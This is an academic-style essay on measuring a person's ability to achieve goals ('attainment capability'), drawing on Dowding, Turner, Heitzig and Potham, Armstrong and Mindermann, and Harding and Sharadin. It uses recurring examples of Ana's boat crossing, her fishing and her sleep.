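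Sen's capabilities are closer to ableness than to ability, since a person who could digest a good meal but cannot get one is not well nourished. In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding (2008) argues that capabilities reduce to individual power, and that Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness matters for measuring them correctly.

Morriss thought that measuring people's power by their resources confuses a power with the thing that provides it, an error he called the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if we measure resources in relation to what other people have. For example, the power that money gives someone depends on how money is distributed. Suppose Ana has 100 coins and a pilot will take whoever offers the most. If nobody else wants the trip, her coins will easily buy it. If a neighbour with 200 coins wants the pilot on the same day, her coins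 may buy nothing. So when we say that Ana's resources stay the same, we also have to say what other people have and want.

Dowding concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power. He mentions studies of US state supreme courts where the judges vote in order of seniority. In those courts, decisions side with the first voters more often than in courts that vote in reverse or random order. A natural explanation is that later voters respond to earlier ones. If so, we would underestimate a senior judge's power if we imagined her voting differently but assumed her colleagues' votes would stay the same.

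The harbour master example raises the same issue, because we can hold fixed either what he does or how he responds. He has left the boat unlocked, and if we hold that fixed, Ana's chance is 0.3. If we instead hold fixed his disposition to lock it when he learns of her plans, her chance is 0. Lewis's and Pearl's methods both support the second option, since his response comes after the change and follows from laws or equations that we have left in place. Using 0.3 requires a reason to hold his conduct fixed, such as wanting to assess Ana's seamanship.

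Other people's goals matter as well as their responses. If all Ana's neighbours were campaigning for a ferry, she would probably get one if she wanted it, without doing anything herself. Dowding calls it "luck" when other people's preferences happen to match one's own, and he holds that power depends partly on luck and partly on the rules of the game.

Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that other people might have, because their AI system lacks information about those people's actual goals. Suppose Ana's neighbour can take the boat before she can. He would take it if he wanted to fish, but he always gardens. Given his actual goal, Ana's chance of success is 0.3. If we count fishing and gardening as equally likely, it falls to 0.15. The lower figure does not depend on the neighbour continuing to prefer gardening, which is useful for an AI system that plans far ahead. But averaging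 also lowers Ana's chance because of a goal the neighbour does not have.

### Goals that pursuit defeats

So far, wanting something has made Ana more likely to get it, or at worst provoked someone else to stop her, but wanting some goals is itself an obstacle to reaching them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed "states that are essentially by-products", which are side effects of things we do for other reasons and tend to elude us when we aim at them directly. For example, an insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep keeps himself awake, and a person can't be spontaneous by working at it. David had a similar problem, since he breathes normally unless he tries to.

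Suppose Ana falls asleep by midnight on 95 nights in 100 when she isn't trying to. If being asleep by midnight became her goal, she would lie there watching the clock and succeed on only 40. Her attainment capability, C(s,g), is therefore 0.4, even though she normally sleeps well. It is meant to measure how often she would succeed if she pursued the goal, and the 0.95 depends on her not pursuing it.

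The oddness may come from thinking of the score as an ability to fall asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an ability as a power that relates a person to an action, so it counts speaking French as an ability but not understanding it. Falling asleep is hardly an action either. But a goal can be any condition a person might want, so a goal family can include things that nobody does on purpose.

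Ana could also use indirect methods, such as having a warm drink, reading a dull book or taking a sleeping pill. Elster recognized that such methods can sometimes produce these states, and a goal-conditioned policy can include these methods, so her score might be well above 0.4. Spontaneity is harder. Ana could go on holiday without any plans and hope to be acting on impulse by the third day, but by then she would probably need to have forgotten why she went. She can't forget if we keep the goal in place at every step, as we did to get 0.7.

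Other goals are impossible to achieve because someone has them. One example is the goal of never having had that very goal. Ana has never had it, so its condition is satisfied. If we suppose that she has it, no policy can satisfy the condition, and she scores 0.

Writing π(s,g) assumes that the situation s and the goal g are separate, so that we can change g while s stays the same. But if s includes a record of what Ana has wanted, we cannot give her a new goal without changing s. If s has no such record, Heitzig and Potham cannot express her strange wish, because they define a goal as a set of states of the world. Few goals are like this. We can leave them out or give them a score of 0, provided that we do the same for everyone we compare.

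Turner mentions the goal that no AI is ever activated, which causes trouble for another reason. A person could do quite well at this goal by leaving the AI off, but the test of non-obstruction involves switching it on. That defeats the goal immediately, so every system fails the test, even one that does nothing.

Turner reasonably sets such goals aside as silly, but it is hard to say exactly which goals this excludes. If we excluded every goal that mentions AI, we would also exclude "no AI ever reads my letters", which someone might seriously want and many systems would not violate. It would be better to exclude only goals that fail as soon as any system is switched on, whatever it does next.

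### How well the imagined person plays

The difference between 0.3 and 0.95 depends on how good we assume Ana is at pursuing her goal, not on when she acquired it or how the harbour master responds.

In one common formal definition, a person's power is how well she could achieve many different goals, on average, if she followed the best possible policy for each. Turner (TurnTrout online) explained what is wrong with this definition in a short talk on 28 June 2020. In his example, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate the soldiers if they saw it. The best policy for almost any goal would therefore start with those twitches and then pursue the goal. By this definition you are still powerful, even though you would never find the right twitches and are about to die.

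The objection does not depend on whether such twitches exist, because the passenger alone in the cockpit raises the same problem without them. One reader of the transcript thought the twitches were plausible but was not sure they were probable, while another pointed to epilepsy as evidence that what people see can disable them.

Learning also makes no difference under this definition. Ana's chance with the best possible moves is 0.95 whether or not she takes lessons, so the lessons add nothing. Robert Miles raised a related worry after the talk. If you are shut in a box and can think of a good plan for getting out, you seem to already have all the power of someone outside. TurnTrout agreed that this is the big issue with defining power by optimal results. He said that someone with consistent beliefs about the future does not expect to gain power, but sees herself gaining it when something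 surprises her, for example if she thought the box was too hard to get out of and then someone let her out.

Still, the best possible policy is useful as an upper limit. If even the best sailor could not make the crossing in Ana's boat, lessons would not help her make it. We can also work out this limit from the boat, the water and the weather, without knowing anything about her mind.

Turner suggested treating a person as running a learning algorithm that takes her experience so far and a goal, and produces a policy. Her power is how well that algorithm would do in her situation, averaged over many goals. A human-level algorithm facing the soldiers would not find the twitches, so the person has little power, which matches common sense. He added that power defined this way is meaningful even in a universe where everyone has only one course of action. In effect, this method changes the goal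 and leaves the rest of the person's mind as it is.

Daniel Filan asked whether agents have a place where we could put in a different goal. A program that has finished learning an Atari game just plays the game. It may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, but it is not obvious where. Turner replied that treating the goal as a separate part is a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power, even if we cannot literally divide a person this way. He agreed that this would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to implement the measure.

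Ben Pace asked how to tell which plans a person could find. Turner suggested limiting how much experience the algorithm gets, or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answers yet. A week with the charts might raise Ana's chance from 0.3 to 0.4, so anyone who reports either figure has to say how much time she had to think.

Turner's account of non-obstruction represents the person's competence as a function that takes a goal and returns a policy. Given the goal of painting the walls blue, it returns the person's plan for doing that. This function does the same job as π does here. The result depends heavily on how clever the person is. Turner points out that if people were superintelligent, switching on a superintelligent machine whose only goal was making paperclips might not matter much to them, because they could still achieve most of their goals.

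He also admits that we can't work out this function for humans. He doesn't think this matters, because he is offering a tool for analysing concepts, not a method for building safe AI. That is a fair defence of the concept, but anyone who wants a number still needs a policy to put into the formula.

### A model of a fallible person

Heitzig and Potham supply one, as an example of how an AI system might model people. With probability ν, the person follows a habit, which may reflect social norms. Otherwise she makes a noisy choice, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

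π(s,g) = ν × habit + (1 − ν) × noisy choice

In the noisy part, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how good she thinks the action is for her goal and β measures how reliably she picks actions she rates higher. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the action she thinks best.

Suppose Ana is sure to meet a squall on the crossing. If she presses on, her chance of arriving is 0.75, and if she turns back it is 0. She follows habit in 60 per cent of her choices (ν = 0.6), and her habit is to turn back. With β at 10, she almost always presses on in the remaining cases, so her chance of arriving is about 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. With β at 0, she would press on in only half of those cases, and her chance would be 0.15. If lessons cut ν to about 0.07 and β were 10, her chance would be about 0.7. This model can therefore represent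 the benefit of lessons, which the best-policy measure could not.

Using the noisy model also changes what counts as helping someone. Suppose a person can choose among several buttons, each of which achieves a different goal. With the best possible policy, she scores 1 for every goal, however many buttons there are. In the noisy model with β = 2, her score for each goal is about 0.88 with two buttons and 0.28 with twenty, because extra buttons make her more likely to press the wrong one. An AI system that used this model would have a reason not to overwhelm people with options.

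Confirmation questions are another example. Suppose someone wants a machine to do either A or B, presses the wrong button one time in ten, and values success slightly less for each step of delay. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, her score is 0.89 if the machine obeys immediately and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm first. For someone who never makes mistakes, asking would lower the score from 0.99 to 0.98.

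However, one assumption in the 2025 version of the model is explicitly "not for realism". The person assumes that the AI system will do the worst thing it has not committed itself to avoiding. The model includes this assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments.

Suppose an AI system runs Ana's harbour and never locks boats, but has not promised to leave them unlocked. The modelled Ana expects the worst, so she thinks setting off is as hopeless as staying at home. If she has no habit to guide her and only one chance to choose, she sets off half the time, and her score is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Once the system promises not to lock the boat, she thinks setting off gives her a 0.3 chance of getting across. With β at 10, she sets off about 95 per cent of the time, and her score rises to about 0.29, even though the system would have left the boat unlocked anyway. This gives the system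 an incentive to make promises, which may well be a good thing. But if the real Ana is less suspicious than the modelled one, the original score of 0.15 understates her chance of getting across.

The model also favours some states of mind over others. β can vary with the situation, so the system has a reason to prefer situations in which people choose more reliably. A system that overestimated β, or underestimated the pull of habit, would overestimate people's power. Heitzig and Potham warn about this kind of "wishful thinking", particularly in the model of human behaviour, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. They suggest estimating β from observations of people, but nobody can observe how Ana chooses in a squall if she never makes the voyage.

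## Whether the missing behaviour can be inferred or observed

We may never see Ana in a squall, but we can see her do many other things. If we could infer from these what she wants and how good she is at getting it, we could work out what she would do with a different goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone is not enough for this inference, even if we know what a person would do in every possible situation.

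A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The *reward function*, R, scores each action in each situation by how well it serves what the person wants. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies how the person acts in each situation, so the planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. We observe only the resulting policy, p(R).

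The planner has the same role as the goal-conditioned policy π(s,g), so we need to know the planner to score a goal Ana does not pursue. But her behaviour shows only what her planner returns for the goal she has, and we do not observe that goal either.

### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose Ana fishes every evening and can go to the reef, the bay or the harbour wall. Her chance of catching a mackerel is 0.9 at the reef, 0.5 in the bay and 0.1 at the wall, and she knows this. She always goes to the bay. How likely would she be to catch a mackerel if that were her goal?

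| What she wants now | How she chooses | Where she goes now | Her chance if she wanted a mackerel |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be in the bay | Picks whatever serves her goal best | The bay | 0.9 |
| To be anywhere but the bay | Picks whatever serves her goal worst | The bay | 0.1 |
| Nothing in particular | Goes to the bay whatever she wants | The bay | 0.5 |

If she wanted mackerel, she would go to the reef under the first explanation, go to the wall under the second, and carry on as before under the third. The second explanation is perverse, and under the third she is an automaton, but all three fit everything she has ever done.

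Watching her for longer would not help, because all three explanations predict that she will go to the bay every evening. If she did go to the reef one night, we could amend each explanation to fit. Perhaps she wanted the reef that night, or wanted to be anywhere else, or always goes to the reef on nights like that.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is. The third explanation of Ana's fishing uses such a planner.

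If we knew that Ana always made the best choice for her goals, we could learn more about those goals by watching her in more varied surroundings. If she might make mistakes, this no longer works, because some pattern of mistakes could explain any choice, whatever her goals.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, does not rule out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out, and the absurd explanations are among the simplest by that measure.

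To see why, suppose we have the shortest program that reproduces everything Ana does. Any goal and planner that fit her behaviour would also reproduce it, so a program for them cannot be much shorter. We can turn the shortest program into any of the three explanations by adding a few lines. For the first, we add "she wants to do what this program says, and she does what she most wants". For the third, we add "she follows this program whatever she wants". All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

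The first explanation seemed sensible for fishing, but applied to Ana's whole life, it implies that she never makes a mistake. If she turned back in a squall, for example, we would have to conclude that she wanted to.

A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour has to describe their mistakes, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include the size of every such bias in every setting. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic explanations are probably longer than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture.

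Even if a realistic explanation of Ana's behaviour turned out to be short, simplicity could not distinguish it from the opposite explanation, which reverses both her reward function R and her planner p. Here −R is the reverse of what Ana wants, and −p is a planner that treats every reward function as if it were reversed. The two reversals cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) and both explanations predict the same behaviour. The program for the opposite explanation is longer by little more than two minus signs.

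The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is a single symbol, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages that can briefly express operations such as "pick the highest". They also consider requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three explanations above, but we could still meet the requirement by using one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

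### Assumptions and evidence from elsewhere

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*.

Heitzig and Potham's model of a fallible person includes an assumption of this kind. If β is positive, Ana is more likely to choose an action the better she thinks it is. This rules out the second explanation of her fishing but not the third, because she might act entirely from habit (ν = 1).

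Suppose she likes the bay, is in the habit of going there, and has a very high β. She will then go to the bay every evening whatever ν is. But if she wanted a mackerel, her chance of catching one would be ν × 0.5 + (1 − ν) × 0.9, which could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. Her fishing record does not narrow that range. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who propose using interaction logs to estimate how well people satisfy their goals, similarly note that their theoretical results apply to actual people only as far as the model of them is accurate.

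It helps to find behaviour whose goal we already know. If Ana says she is trying to catch a mackerel, and we believe her, we can learn a good deal about her planner from one evening's fishing. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research that learns planners from examples with known goals, and research that starts from the assumption that choices are nearly rational. To infer how well Ana could make the crossing, we would still have to assume that she plans a voyage much as she plans an evening's fishing.

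People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So two assessors could watch Ana for years and credit her with different planners, and therefore different amounts of power.

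One could also look at the process that produces the behaviour. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls, so the better hand will win the money. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and his confidence has convinced her that she will lose.

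These goals are exact opposites, but calling is a sensible way to pursue either. If we could see whether Alice's reasoning relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, we could tell which goal she had. But first we would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and we can't infer that from her behaviour either.

The ambiguity is a particular problem when someone has tampered with a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose behaviour a machine has overridden. Her behaviour could mean that she is still rational but wants something new, or that she wants what she always wanted but now does what the machine has arranged regardless.

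The brainwashed cult member raises the same problem. We stipulated earlier that she would walk out if she wanted to. Someone who had only watched her could not rule out that she would stay even if she wanted to leave, in which case her score for leaving should be 0.

### Changing the desires of simulated people

In a simulation, researchers can change what someone wants and see what happens. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to test whether a neural network could predict the effect of such a change.

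The simulated walkers move around a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as getting food, studying and exercising. Each walker has fixed preferences, and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. For each trip, the simulation picks a category according to the walker's preferences and then a destination in it that the walker believes is open. The walker goes there by a route close to the shortest one.

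The researchers trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 walkers, along with the walkers' true preferences and beliefs. After training, it receives only routes. It uses a walker's other trips to estimate what the walker wants and believes, then combines these estimates with the first part of the current trip to predict the destination. Because the estimates are explicit, the researchers could overwrite them, for example by replacing a desire to attend class with a desire for food and leaving everything else unchanged.

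When the network had seen half of the current route, overwriting the desire raised the probability it gave to the new category by an average of 0.14 to 0.34, depending on the walkers and the type of edit. To check whether the new predictions were correct, the researchers made the same kind of change to the simulated walker, ran the simulation to get a new destination, and compared it with the network's prediction.

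| False beliefs in the simulation | Walkers | First guess correct | Correct destination in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Seen in training | 9.0% | 33.4% |
| Few | New | 9.5% | 36.0% |
| Many | Seen in training | 18.1% | 43.3% |
| Many | New | 21.5% | 47.2% |

Random guessing among 24 destinations would be right about 4 per cent of the time with one guess and 21 per cent with five. The network did better, but its first guess was right at most about 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited beliefs instead of desires, its first guess was right 6 to 9 per cent of the time.

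These figures are better than they look because the simulation picks destinations partly at random. If a walker liked four cafés equally, even the best possible predictor would be right only a quarter of the time. Doering and colleagues describe their result as consistency under controlled conditions and do not claim to have solved the general problem of predicting what people would do.

They also do not claim that anyone could recover desires from behaviour alone. The network learned from the walkers' true preferences, which nobody has for real people, and the simulation guarantees that walkers head sensibly for their destinations. Armstrong and Mindermann say we need extra data and assumptions of these kinds.

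The test was also fairly easy for our purposes. Most walkers sometimes want food and sometimes want to study, so the network had usually seen similar walkers pursuing the substituted desire, whereas Ana has never tried to leave the island. The network also predicts only where a walker would go, but C(s,g) depends on how likely the person is to get there.

For real people, Doering and colleagues suggest using natural experiments. For example, if a transport authority announces at a known time that a station is closed, researchers can check whether a model correctly predicts how travellers respond. Something similar might work for goals. If several of Ana's neighbours suddenly had a reason to visit the next island, we could see how well they managed the trip, although they might be better sailors than she is.

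### Giving people the goal

A more direct method is to give someone the goal and watch what she does. If we offered Ana a prize for a mackerel and she went straight to the reef, we would have good but not conclusive evidence against the second and third explanations of her fishing. A defender of the second could still say that she didn't want the prize and picked the reef because it was the worst way to avoid winning it. To learn anything from the experiment, we have to assume that the offer gave her the goal we intended.

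Work psychologists make a similar assumption when they distinguish *typical performance*, what people do on an ordinary day, from *maximum performance*, what they can do when they try hard. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied this distinction to jobs in 1988. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) explains that in a maximum-performance test, people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. If these conditions make everyone try hard, the remaining differences between people should mostly reflect ability.

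In 1993, DuBois, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found that general mental ability predicted supermarket cashiers' maximum speed slightly better than their typical speed. We would expect this if effort has more influence on an ordinary shift than in a test. But according to Klehe and Anderson, such studies had not checked whether people try harder under maximum-performance conditions.

Klehe and Anderson checked this with 138 student volunteers, who spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer products on two retailers' websites. The list had 103 products, more than anyone had got through in a trial run. They blocked the sites' quick-search functions, so people had to click through the catalogues and tell apart products with almost identical names. They wanted a task that people could learn in minutes and would soon tire of. Eight of the original 150 volunteers left early, most out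 of boredom.

The volunteers worked under both typical and maximum conditions, and they were significantly more motivated under the maximum conditions. Differences in their results then depended less on how hard they worked and more on their knowledge and skill. This supports the 1988 account and suggests that ordinary performance can be a poor guide to what people could do if they cared more.

A test may not make everyone care equally. Kirk and Brown found in 2003 that people's confidence in their ability and their need for achievement still predicted how well they did on a maximum-performance test. Klehe and Anderson reply that confidence partly reflects real ability, so some correlation is unsurprising. They also treat typical and maximum performance as two ends of a scale, so a test may raise people's effort without bringing it to its limit.

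For a short task, such a test comes close to measuring attainment capability. Suppose a cashier scans 15 items a minute on an ordinary shift but 22 in a ten-minute test. If the goal is to scan as many items as possible in ten minutes, 22 a minute is the relevant figure, because her skills and till are the same and only her goal has changed. If the goal is to be the shop's fastest cashier over a whole year, we learn much less from the test, because it doesn't show whether she could keep up that pace all year or how much faster she would get with practice.

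Ana's crossing has the same limits. Asking her to sail on Saturday and do her best would test the 0.3 figure, but to observe the 0.7 figure we would have to keep her interested for a year.

A single attempt by Ana would also show only whether she arrived that time. Estimating a 0.3 chance of arriving with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 21 independent attempts, and Ana's would not be independent, because she would learn from each one. Researchers could instead test many people once each, but that would estimate the group's average chance, not Ana's.

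Another difficulty is that paying people gives them a different goal. If we offered Ana 50 coins to cross, she would want the coins, and the crossing would only be a way to get them. She might reasonably decide in the first squall that 50 coins was not worth it, but press on if she longed to see the next island. Turning back would therefore show her policy for getting 50 coins, not her policy for seeing the island. The volunteers who left the price-search experiment also gave up their reward, although they could presumably have kept typing in prices.

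Offering more money might help, but we would not know how much to offer. For a large enough sum, Ana might take risks that she would never take to see another island, and then her score would be too high. Money substitutes best for a goal when the task is brief and safe, because almost any reason for doing such a task would lead to the same behaviour.

### What it is for a model to try

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems with machine-learning models, because they can restart a model from the same state as often as they like, so it learns nothing between attempts. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes a version of the conditional analysis for such models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Requiring reliable success avoids the problem with Austin's golfer.

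Harding and Sharadin first ask how we would test a claim about anyone's ability. To find out whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, we might show him some vases whose authenticity we already know and check his answers. Each vase is a *query*, and matching the known answer is the *success condition*. For a model that adds two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, and the success condition is giving their correct sum.

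Test queries should resemble the cases we want to learn about. We could use vases from another dynasty to judge Kevin's skill with Ming vases only if the two kinds were similar enough. Likewise, if people will use a model mainly to classify reviews of romantic comedies, a fair test should include many of those reviews.

This describes success but not trying. Harding and Sharadin treat models as non-agents for convenience, without settling whether any are agents, so they cannot simply say that a model tries when it wants to succeed. Their main aim in the paper is to define "tried" precisely for machine learning.

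This is difficult with language models, for example. Suppose someone asks a model to complete an arithmetic test as a struggling pupil would, and it writes that 47 + 38 = 75. The answer is wrong, but it imitates the pupil well. It is evidence against the model's ability to add only if the model was, in some sense, trying to add. We cannot define trying as whatever leads to the right answer, because then every model that ever gave a right answer would succeed whenever it tried.

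We also have to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes a list of units of text and scores each possible next unit. They treat everything around this function as background conditions, including the tokenizer that splits text into units, the method for choosing among the scored units, and any hidden instructions or content filters the developer has added.

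These conditions can change the result while the core function stays the same. For example, splitting the text differently can improve a model's performance, so a low score under one set-up may understate what the model can do. A filter that blocks a correct answer is like the harbour master's lock. It matters if we are asking what the public can get from the product, but not if we are asking about the core function.

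## What counts as achieving a goal that was never pursued

Judging whether Ana has achieved a goal is harder than marking a sum like 47 + 38, which has one correct answer. It is especially hard if she has never pursued the goal, because she has never had a reason to decide what would count as achieving it.

The simplest definition treats a goal as a set of states, and the person achieves the goal when the world enters one of them. For the crossing, the set contains every state in which Ana is on the next island, regardless of the weather or the condition of the boat. Heitzig and Potham chose this definition because they want an AI system to rely on the structure of its world model (which states can follow which) and to need as little understanding as possible of what goals mean to people.

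The definition gives an odd score to goals that are already satisfied. Ana is in the village now, so "be in the village" scores 1 even if a flood will wash the village away tomorrow. To measure whether she could stay, we have to put a date in the goal, such as "be in the village on the last day of next year". *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* similarly requires that no state in a goal lead to another state in the same goal. The goal can then be reached only once, so the probability of reaching it can serve as the score.

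### Six conditions on the score

Heitzig and Potham do not begin by defining C(s,g) as a probability. They begin with six axioms that they think any measure of attainment capability should satisfy:

1. The score depends only on how likely each course of events is, given how the person would pursue g, how the AI system acts, and how other people act on average across their possible goals.
2. The score is 0 if and only if there is no chance of reaching the goal.
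3. The score is 1 if the person has already reached the goal. Otherwise it is below 1, because goals can become irrelevant over time.
4. Until the person reaches the goal or the model ends, her score depends only on the scores she might have one step later and on their probabilities.
5. Higher scores one step later mean a higher score now, and small changes in them have small effects.
6. If two situations share a possible next step, with the same probability, then the score of that step does not affect which situation is better.

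The last axiom is the least obvious. Suppose Ana can take a northern or a southern route, and both have a 0.1 chance that her sail will tear on the first day and leave her in the same place whichever route she chose. However bad that would be, the risk is the same on both routes, so it can't be a reason to prefer one.

With the help of a standard theorem from decision theory, Heitzig and Potham prove that any score satisfying the axioms has the form

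C(s,g) = F(expected value of f(C(s′,g)))

whenever the person has not reached the goal and the model has not ended. Here s′ is the next state, and f and F are continuous, increasing functions. The axioms do not determine which functions. Heitzig and Potham considered adding stricter axioms but thought them hard to defend, so they made what they call a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest functions that work. They let f leave each score unchanged and let F multiply the average by a discount γ between 0 and 1. This gives a *recursion*, a rule that calculates each score from later ones:

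- C(s,g) = 1 if s is one of the goal's states.
- C(s,g) = 0 if the model ends at s without the person having reached the goal.
- Otherwise, C(s,g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′,g).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and each step takes a day. Ana is certain to reach a halfway rock on the first day. On the second, she has a 0.3 chance of landing on the next island and a 0.7 chance of turning back for good. We calculate her score backwards from the end. It is 1 on the island and 0 if she has turned back, so at the rock it is 0.9 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0) = 0.27. At the quay, where she starts, it is 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.243.

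Ana's chance of arriving is 0.3, and the discount for delay lowers her score to 0.243. The score also depends on how long a step is. If we divided the same two days into ten steps and left γ at 0.9, her score would fall to about 0.105, so the discount must apply to a fixed length of time.

The choice of functions matters too. We could instead let f square each score and let F take the square root of the average and multiply it by 0.9. This also satisfies all six axioms, but it raises Ana's score at the quay to about 0.444 and can reverse a ranking. Suppose one boat gives her an even chance of arriving tomorrow, with no second try, and another is certain to get her there in seven days. The slow boat scores higher with Heitzig and Potham's functions (0.478 to 0.45), but the fast boat scores higher with the alternative (0.636 to 0.478). How much risk is worth taking to save time therefore depends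 on the pragmatic choice of f and F, not on the axioms alone.

### Goals about whole histories

Some goals concern what happens along the way as well as how things end. Suppose Ana's goal is to stay out of the back room of the harbour office for the next thirty days. If we see her at home on day 12, we can't tell whether she went in on day 3.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore define a goal as a set of whole histories within a fixed window of time. For each history, they find the *certificate time*, which is the first moment at which events so far guarantee success. For the crossing, this is the moment Ana lands. For "eat an apple after finishing the coffee", another of their examples, it is when she has eaten the apple, having finished the coffee first. For "never enter the room", it is the end of day 30, because she could still enter until then.

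A history that succeeds at certificate time τ scores γ^τ, and one that fails scores 0. The attainment capability is the average score over the histories that might result from pursuing the goal, weighted by their probabilities. When the goal is to reach a state, this gives the same answer as the recursion.

Discounting gives a strange result for the back room. Ana can easily stay out of it for thirty days, but with γ at 0.9 per day her score is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. That is less than a fifth of her score for a voyage she will probably abandon. Discounting makes some sense for the voyage, since she might lose interest before she arrives, but less for avoiding the room, because she gets what she wants every day she stays out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow γ to be 1, which makes the score the plain probability of success. Ana then scores 1 for avoiding the room, which seems right.

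The certificate can also come later than common sense suggests. If the harbour office burned down on day 3, Ana would be safe from then on, but the certificate time would still be day 30, because the definition covers every sequence of states, including impossible ones in which she enters the office after the fire. This delay makes no difference if γ is 1.

We can turn a history goal back into a set of states by including in each state a full record of how it came about. The original recursion then works unchanged, but the number of states can become enormous. If the world could be in any of ten conditions each day, there would be 10³⁰ possible records after thirty days.

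Neither method can handle a goal with no end date. If Ana wants never to enter the room and we set no time limit, her success is not guaranteed at any point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept this as a limitation of their approach.

They also sometimes define success to make a proof work. One of their results requires that no history satisfies two goals, so they count only the first target a person reaches. By that rule, if Ana opened a shop on her way to becoming a sailor, the crossing would not count as a success even if she later made it. They describe this as a device for analysis and do not claim that people care which target comes first.

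### Getting what one wants without trying

Ana scores 1 for staying in the village, but she would also stay if she never thought about it. Should we say that she is *able* to stay, or only that she will?

The political theorist Brian Barry separated luck from decisiveness in "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980). Lukes and Haglund explain in *Power and Luck* (2005) that Barry's *luck* is how likely you are to get your way without trying, and his *decisiveness* is how much trying adds to that chance. Their sum is the chance of success if you try, which is what C(s,g) measures when there is no discount.

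| Goal | Chance if Ana tries | Luck | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the village | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Open a shop | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sail to the next island | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Be asleep by midnight | 0.4 | 0.95 | −0.55 |

The 0.1 in the second row is based on the assumption that an aunt might leave Ana a shop. The last row is the earlier case in which trying to fall asleep keeps her awake, so her decisiveness is negative.

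Ana scores highest on the goal that depends on her least. Heitzig and Potham's combined figure, individual power, corrects for this in one extreme case. If an outcome is certain whatever a person does, and her possible goals are that outcome and its alternatives, her individual power is zero bits, although her score for that outcome is still 1.

Barry thought people have more power the more opposition they can overcome. He distinguished this from decisiveness, which depends on what other people happen to want. Nobody minds Ana staying in her house at the moment, so she is not decisive. She still has some power to stay if her title deed would let her keep the house against neighbours who wanted it, even though she has never had to use that power. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the distinction with countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa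 Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

To calculate luck, we also have to say what the person does when she is not trying. This is fairly easy for an unpursued goal, because we can look at her actual life. Ana isn't trying to reach the next island, and she never gets there. But she does want to stay in the village, so to calculate her luck for that goal, we have to imagine her not trying to stay. If she had no particular goal, she would probably stay anyway, and her luck would be 1. If she were trying to cross to the island instead, she would end up back in the village seven times in ten, and her luck would be 0.7.

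Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare how often people satisfy the goal they are pursuing with how often they would satisfy a goal picked at random from the family. Using this comparison would settle the question by convention. Suppose the family contains staying, the shop and the crossing, and ignore the aunt. Ana stays with probability 1 if she pursues staying, 1 if she pursues the shop and 0.7 if she pursues the crossing. The average is 0.9, so her decisiveness about staying is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Across all three goals, she achieves the one she is pursuing 60 per cent of the time, against about 39 per cent by chance.

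Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose estimating these two rates from interaction logs. We would have to know which goal each person was pursuing, and the logs would contain no information about goals that nobody pursued. The chance rate also depends on the goal family, so adding a goal can change the rate for Ana.

Treating luck and power as separate faces a more basic objection. Keith Dowding argues that some groups are "systematically lucky", meaning that the way society works gets them what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists. Governments that want to be re-elected avoid damaging the economy, so they tend to protect business interests even when no business asks them to.

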